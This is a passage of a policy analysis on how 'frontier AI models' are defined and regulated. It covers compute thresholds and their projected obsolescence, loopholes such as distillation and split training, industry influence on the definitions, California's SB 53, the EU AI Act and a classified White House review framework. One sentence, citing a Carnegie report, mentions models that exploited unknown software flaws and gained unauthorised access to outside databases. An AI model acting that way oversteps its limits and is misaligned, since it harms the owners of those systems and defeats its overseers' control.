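The first model to pass 10^26 was probably xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). That report projects how many notable models will cross each threshold, based on trends in spending, hardware and the number of models released. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a separate forecast for the EU's threshold.

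| Threshold | Date | Models above it | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | mid-2025 | 33, and 22 more that might be | count | Epoch AI |
| 10^25 | end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | forecast | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10^26 | May 2026 | 3 | count | CSIS, from Epoch AI's data |
| 10^26 | start of 2027 | about 30 (10 to 80) | projection | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | start of 2030 | 235 (61 to 528) | projection | Epoch AI |

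The count of three for May 2026 is almost certainly too low. It includes Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 but no models from Anthropic or Google, and Epoch's earlier list had put GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25. CSIS also reports only about fifteen models between the two thresholds, although Epoch had found 33 above 10^25 a year earlier and a model's training compute cannot decrease. The most likely explanation is that the newer figure leaves out models whose developers disclose too little for a confident estimate.

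A rough calculation in the online discussion *My picture of the present in AI* supports that explanation. A cluster that can perform 4 × 10^20 low-precision operations a second would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 in three months at 40% of its capacity. From this, the discussion estimates that training Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27 operations, ten times the California threshold. Anthropic has not confirmed the assumed cluster size or training time, but the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of ten for the model to fall below the threshold.

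A fixed threshold also falls further behind the largest training runs each year. In Epoch's median projection, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. If that trend holds, a threshold equal to today's largest run will be about a fifth of the largest run in one year and about 1% in three. In the same projection, only 11 of the models released in 2030 use at least a tenth as much training compute as that year's largest run.

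The Center for Data Innovation objects that a compute threshold meant to cover a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, many of which pose no catastrophic risk. This is a flaw if the threshold is meant to track the frontier, because it should then rise as the frontier advances. Epoch concludes that regulators must either raise their thresholds or cope with large numbers of models. But if the threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of risk, the growing list of models may simply be accurate. The number of models also overstates the burden under state laws, which place duties on developers. A company with ten frontier models needs only one framework, though it must publish a report for each model it releases.

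### Objections and possible repairs

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so models trained with just under a fixed threshold of compute become more capable, and possibly more dangerous, every year. Anderljung and colleagues recognized this in 2023 and suggested using a formula to lower the threshold as new models improve on standard benchmarks, much as US laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

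If the operations needed for a given level of capability halved each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25 within three years to keep covering models at that level. That is close to the EU's present threshold. But the growing number of large models is the main argument for raising the threshold. No formula can satisfy both a legislature that wants to regulate only the leading models and one that wants to regulate every model above a fixed level of capability. A falling threshold would also make planning harder, unless the law applied the threshold in force when a training run began.

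Distillation is harder to deal with. Suppose another company trains a small model on the illustrative model's answers, using 5 × 10^24 operations of its own. The small model may have much of the large one's ability while staying below even the EU's threshold. On a natural reading, the state laws do not add the large model's training to the small one's total, because the small model is a new model rather than a modification of the large one. If the original developer instead pruned its model (removed the less useful parameters), the result would be a modified version, and its total would still be 1.035 × 10^26 operations. Two small models of equal ability could thus have different legal status because their developers made them differently.

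New York's original text tried to close this gap with a rule for distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train. CSIS doubts that this would have worked for long, since other techniques might also produce small but powerful models. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would instead cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent more than $100 million on models over the previous twelve months. This could cover a model whose final training run was cheap but built on expensive earlier work. It would not cover a company that cheaply copies another developer's model. The EU's power to designate a model below the threshold handles that case best, although developers then can't be certain in advance whether their models will be covered.

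Newer reasoning models raise a different problem, because much of their computing happens after training, when they answer questions. Two models with the same training compute can perform very differently if one spends far longer on each question. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its scores. The state laws count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason this way, but not the computing it then uses to answer questions. It is hard to see how they could, since that amount depends on the user and may rise years after release.

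A developer might also split its training into several runs, each below the threshold. The state laws prevent this within one company by adding the runs together, but they work less well when two companies are involved. Suppose the illustrative model's developer stops at 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company trains the model further with 2 × 10^25. The resulting model, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, seems to be a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold, and neither company has. On that reading, nobody has duties towards the model. Anderljung and colleagues had foreseen later training by others and proposed minimal requirements for openly releasing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, but the states adopted a single threshold instead.

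These gaps matter less if the compute count only decides whose models to examine more closely. SB 53 works partly in this way. Once a large developer has crossed the compute threshold, its framework must describe how it tests whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer designs the tests itself. Testing can correct the error when the threshold includes a harmless model, but not when it misses a dangerous one, because nobody is obliged to test that model.

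How imprecise a threshold can acceptably be also depends on what the law requires of developers who cross it. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Newsom's objection that the threshold might miss dangerous smaller models applies equally to SB 53, and the legislature acknowledged in the text that such models may need further legislation. But for a smaller company that crosses 10^26 with a harmless model, the main burden is publishing a report, much of which it would probably have written anyway.

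## Who writes the definition and who may change it

Companies that build frontier models helped write several of the best-known definitions of the term. The clearest case is the Frontier ModelForum. Its member companies fund it through fees, hold the seats on its board and use it to set the test that other companies must pass to join. They can change that test when they like, as they did when they replaced the 2023 wording with the twelve-month rule.

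The Forum's membership rule puts no duties on outsiders, so who wrote it matters less than who writes texts meant to guide governments. "Frontier AI Regulation" had 24 authors, including people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies likely to fall under the rules it proposed. The paper warned of a possible pro-industry bias and said it was not the authors' role to set the scope of regulation. Yet its example figure of 10^26 operations later appeared in President Biden's executive order and in three states' laws. The order's drafters may have reached the number independently, but if they took it from the paper, its authors helped set that scope.

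### What the UK government borrowed

The UK government acknowledged that its 2023 definition built on those of companies and civil society. A comparison of the wording suggests that these included the two texts of July 2023.

| | White paper, 6 July 2023 | Forum, 26 July 2023 | UK government, autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | "highly capable foundation models" | "large-scale machine-learning models" | "highly capable general-purpose AI models" |
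| Breadth | implied by "foundation" | "can perform a wide variety of tasks" | "can perform a wide variety of tasks" |
| Condition | "could possess dangerous capabilities" | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |

The UK's phrase about breadth is identical to the Forum's, and its condition differs by only a few words. The British drafters very probably worked from the Forum's text, or from an earlier draft that the Forum also used. "Highly capable" may come from the white paper.

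The shared phrases are not evidence that any company asked for them or gained by them, and the government widened the Forum's test by adding "match". But the government left out the white paper's condition about danger, although danger was the reason for the summit. Whatever the companies' influence, the resulting public definition measures models against the leading companies' own products.

### Where the term came from

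The Forum was at least third to use "frontier model", though some press reports credited it with coining the term. Shevlane and colleagues had used and defined the idea in "Model evaluation for extreme risks" in May 2023, and the white paper followed on 6 July. The companies' staff helped to write the May paper, so the term's origin is still close to the companies.

"Frontier" was a figure of speech for the leading edge of research long before 2023. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, called his 1945 report on science policy *Science, the Endless Frontier*. In 2023, people began using the word to mark out a class of products for special rules.

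### Objections to the term

*The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) argues that people worried about existential risk promoted the term "frontier AI" and that the UK government then spread it through the summit and by renaming its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Helfrich thinks the term adds to AI hype and draws attention away from harms people already suffer and toward imagined future catastrophes. Consumer and privacy groups made a similar complaint in 2025 about terms that steer policy away from present harms.

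Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, object to the frontier metaphor. They argue that in American history, the idea of a frontier gave people permission for conquest and exploitation by presenting land as free for the taking. In their view, companies that describe AI as a frontier invite the public to see their expansion the same way.

The objection to the "frontier" metaphor has little bearing on who ends up with legal duties, since the EU's AI Act regulates much the same group of models without using the word. Helfrich's objection is about priorities, and it has some support in California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before they passed the state's frontier law, lists deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and job losses among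 the harms AI has already caused. The bill's safety duties cover only catastrophic risk, not these harms.

Defenders reply that other laws deal with the remaining harms. Anderljung and colleagues offered frontier rules as one part of AI policy, and the Center for Data Innovation describes discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data as a separate layer, which Colorado and California cover with rules on automated decisions. Those rules apply to how people use a system, regardless of who built it. This is a good answer where a legislature has passed both kinds of law, but a poor one where frontier bills took up time that legislators might have spent on the other kind, and it is hard to establish whether that happened.

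Helfrich's description of severe harms as imaginary is the part of the case that has aged worst. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observe that risks once thought hypothetical are now documented. They cite models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

Defenders also point out that the companies know the most about the technology. Ziosi and colleagues accept this and describe SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. But the companies' knowledge is a stronger reason to consult them about tests and safeguards than to let them decide who has to follow the rules, since they have an obvious interest in that decision.

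The pool of experts outside the companies is small, and people move between employers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of three leaders of the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, and he helped write *Trust but Verify*. He has since joined Anthropic. One of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the California agency that receives companies' incident reports. These moves make it difficult for a government to find expert advisers with no past or future connection to the companies concerned, though they do not show that anyone's earlier work was biased.

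A third defence of a narrow definition is that it spares small developers, who could not easily afford to meet the same duties. The compute thresholds largely achieve this, but trade groups still fought over the scope of California's law.

### California moves the power to its legislature

In 2024, an amended text of SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier law, would have let officials revise its definition every year (LegiScan, *CA SB1047*). A new Frontier Model Division, supervised by a Board of Frontier Models, would have issued the updates as regulations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

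The group that Newsom then appointed also wanted definitions to be easy to update. LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed in its comments on the group's draft (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025) and warned that numerical thresholds were especially likely to become obsolete. In its final report of June 2025, the group advised policymakers to provide ways to change the numbers and to replace the metrics altogether.

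SB 53 at first let California's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, so that the bill would keep up with the technology, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025). By September, legislators had removed this power as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

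The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two business associations, still opposed the bill in September. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it. The industry was divided, but opponents won a narrower law whose scope is harder to change.

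There was a reasonable argument for removing the Attorney General's power to decide which companies SB 53 covers. The Attorney General also enforces the law, and being able to both set its coverage and sue companies under it gives one official a great deal of discretion. Anderljung and colleagues had worried about regulators who keep expanding their own remit. SB 1047's separate board would have met that objection, but it would have required a new agency.

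SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which set the law's scope. Only the legislature can act on the advice. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. On the same timetable, a change recommended in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028, by which time the largest training run would have grown more than fourfold if Epoch AI's projected trend holds.

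The department has to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, aligning with any definition in federal law or regulation as far as SB 53's purposes allow
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell, before they start to train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them
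- how simple it is to decide whether a developer or model is covered
- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer

A compute threshold does well on the third and fourth criteria, because developers can apply it to a planned training run with a short calculation. It does less well on the fifth, because outsiders rarely know how much compute a developer used. Outsiders can verify a comparison test more easily by running benchmarks on a released model, but nobody can run them before the model exists. A danger test does badly on all three criteria. Given all the criteria, the department will probably keep some kind of compute threshold, whatever number it recommends.

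They give less guidance on the computing threshold. The law's stated aim is for "frontier model" to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected pressure to lower it, since more efficient training may reduce the computing needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. The committee also noted that the department may recommend criteria based on capabilities. The department could therefore justify a higher threshold, a lower one or a different kind of test.

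The aim for "large frontier developer" is more helpful. The term should cover "well-resourced" developers, which would give the department grounds to count investor funding as well as revenue. The definition could then include a start-up with billions in funding and almost no sales.

The department accepted comments through an online form until 1 June 2026 and told contributors that it might publish all responses under their names. As of August 2026, the report's entry in a public register, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed due dates as far ahead as 2039 but no completed report.

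### The European Commission and a proposed federal definition

According to the Center for Data Innovation, Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, amend the threshold by delegated act, and cites improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under powers granted in existing legislation. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it, but neither has to approve it, so the Commission can act much faster than a legislature passing a new law.

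The Commission can also bring individual models under the definition without changing the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists other evidence it can use, including the number of parameters, the size of the training data, benchmark results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert it to models that the numerical threshold misses. This wider discretion concentrates lobbying on officials instead of legislators.

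The Center for Data Innovation proposed something similar for the United States in August 2026. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, to write a "dynamic" definition and a process for updating it. CAISI would consult the private sector and base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. If Congress put this definition into federal law or regulation, California's Department of Technology would have to align its recommendations with it where possible, so one federal definition might gradually replace the separate state ones.

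CAISI has the technical staff for this work, but a definition based on capabilities is only as credible as the tests behind it. On 26 June 2026, US Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, President Trump had given a different agency the job of deciding what counts as a frontier model. If CAISI wrote the definition but kept its test results private, a developer could not see how CAISI had applied it to anyone else.

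### The White House's secret threshold

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, created the category of "covered frontier model". It directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to qualify. The order gives no numerical threshold or public description of the models it covers. Because hacking is the only danger it tests for, a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

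The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the meaning of "frontier model" as an unsettled question. Officials completed the framework at the start of August and went through it with technology companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the details would go only to participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Five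 of those six were members of the Frontier Model Forum in 2025.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to models with openly available weights. The June order contains no such exemption, so officials appear to have narrowed the category in a document that the public cannot read. The exemption makes some sense if the test is how a model compares with others, since open models were less capable than the best closed ones, but it is hard to defend if the test is danger, because a developer cannot recall published weights.

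More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy strengthens the biggest companies, since officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Open-source developers are reportedly exempt from the review, though they can't confirm it. If they are, the disadvantage falls mainly on small companies with closed models, which may have to pass a review whose terms their larger rivals already know.

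Companies may also have less freedom than the word "voluntary" suggests. Gao (高, 2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in mid-June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the website Lawfare, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The case for a public definition grows stronger as the system becomes more compulsory in practice.

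The government has reason to keep the hacking tests classified, because published test problems could show attackers what to look for and let developers train their models to score just under the threshold. It could still publish which kinds of model are exempt and how a developer can challenge a decision without creating either risk.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests a way to check the tests without publishing them. It objects mainly that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers, though their review would add time and cost. Federal agencies would still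 make the final decision.

The non-profit Protect Democracy has gone to court to try to obtain the text, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published around the start of November, reports that the government reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to hand over key documents. A developer that was not at the August meeting can still ask the government whether its model is a covered frontier model, but it has no published standard to check the answer against.
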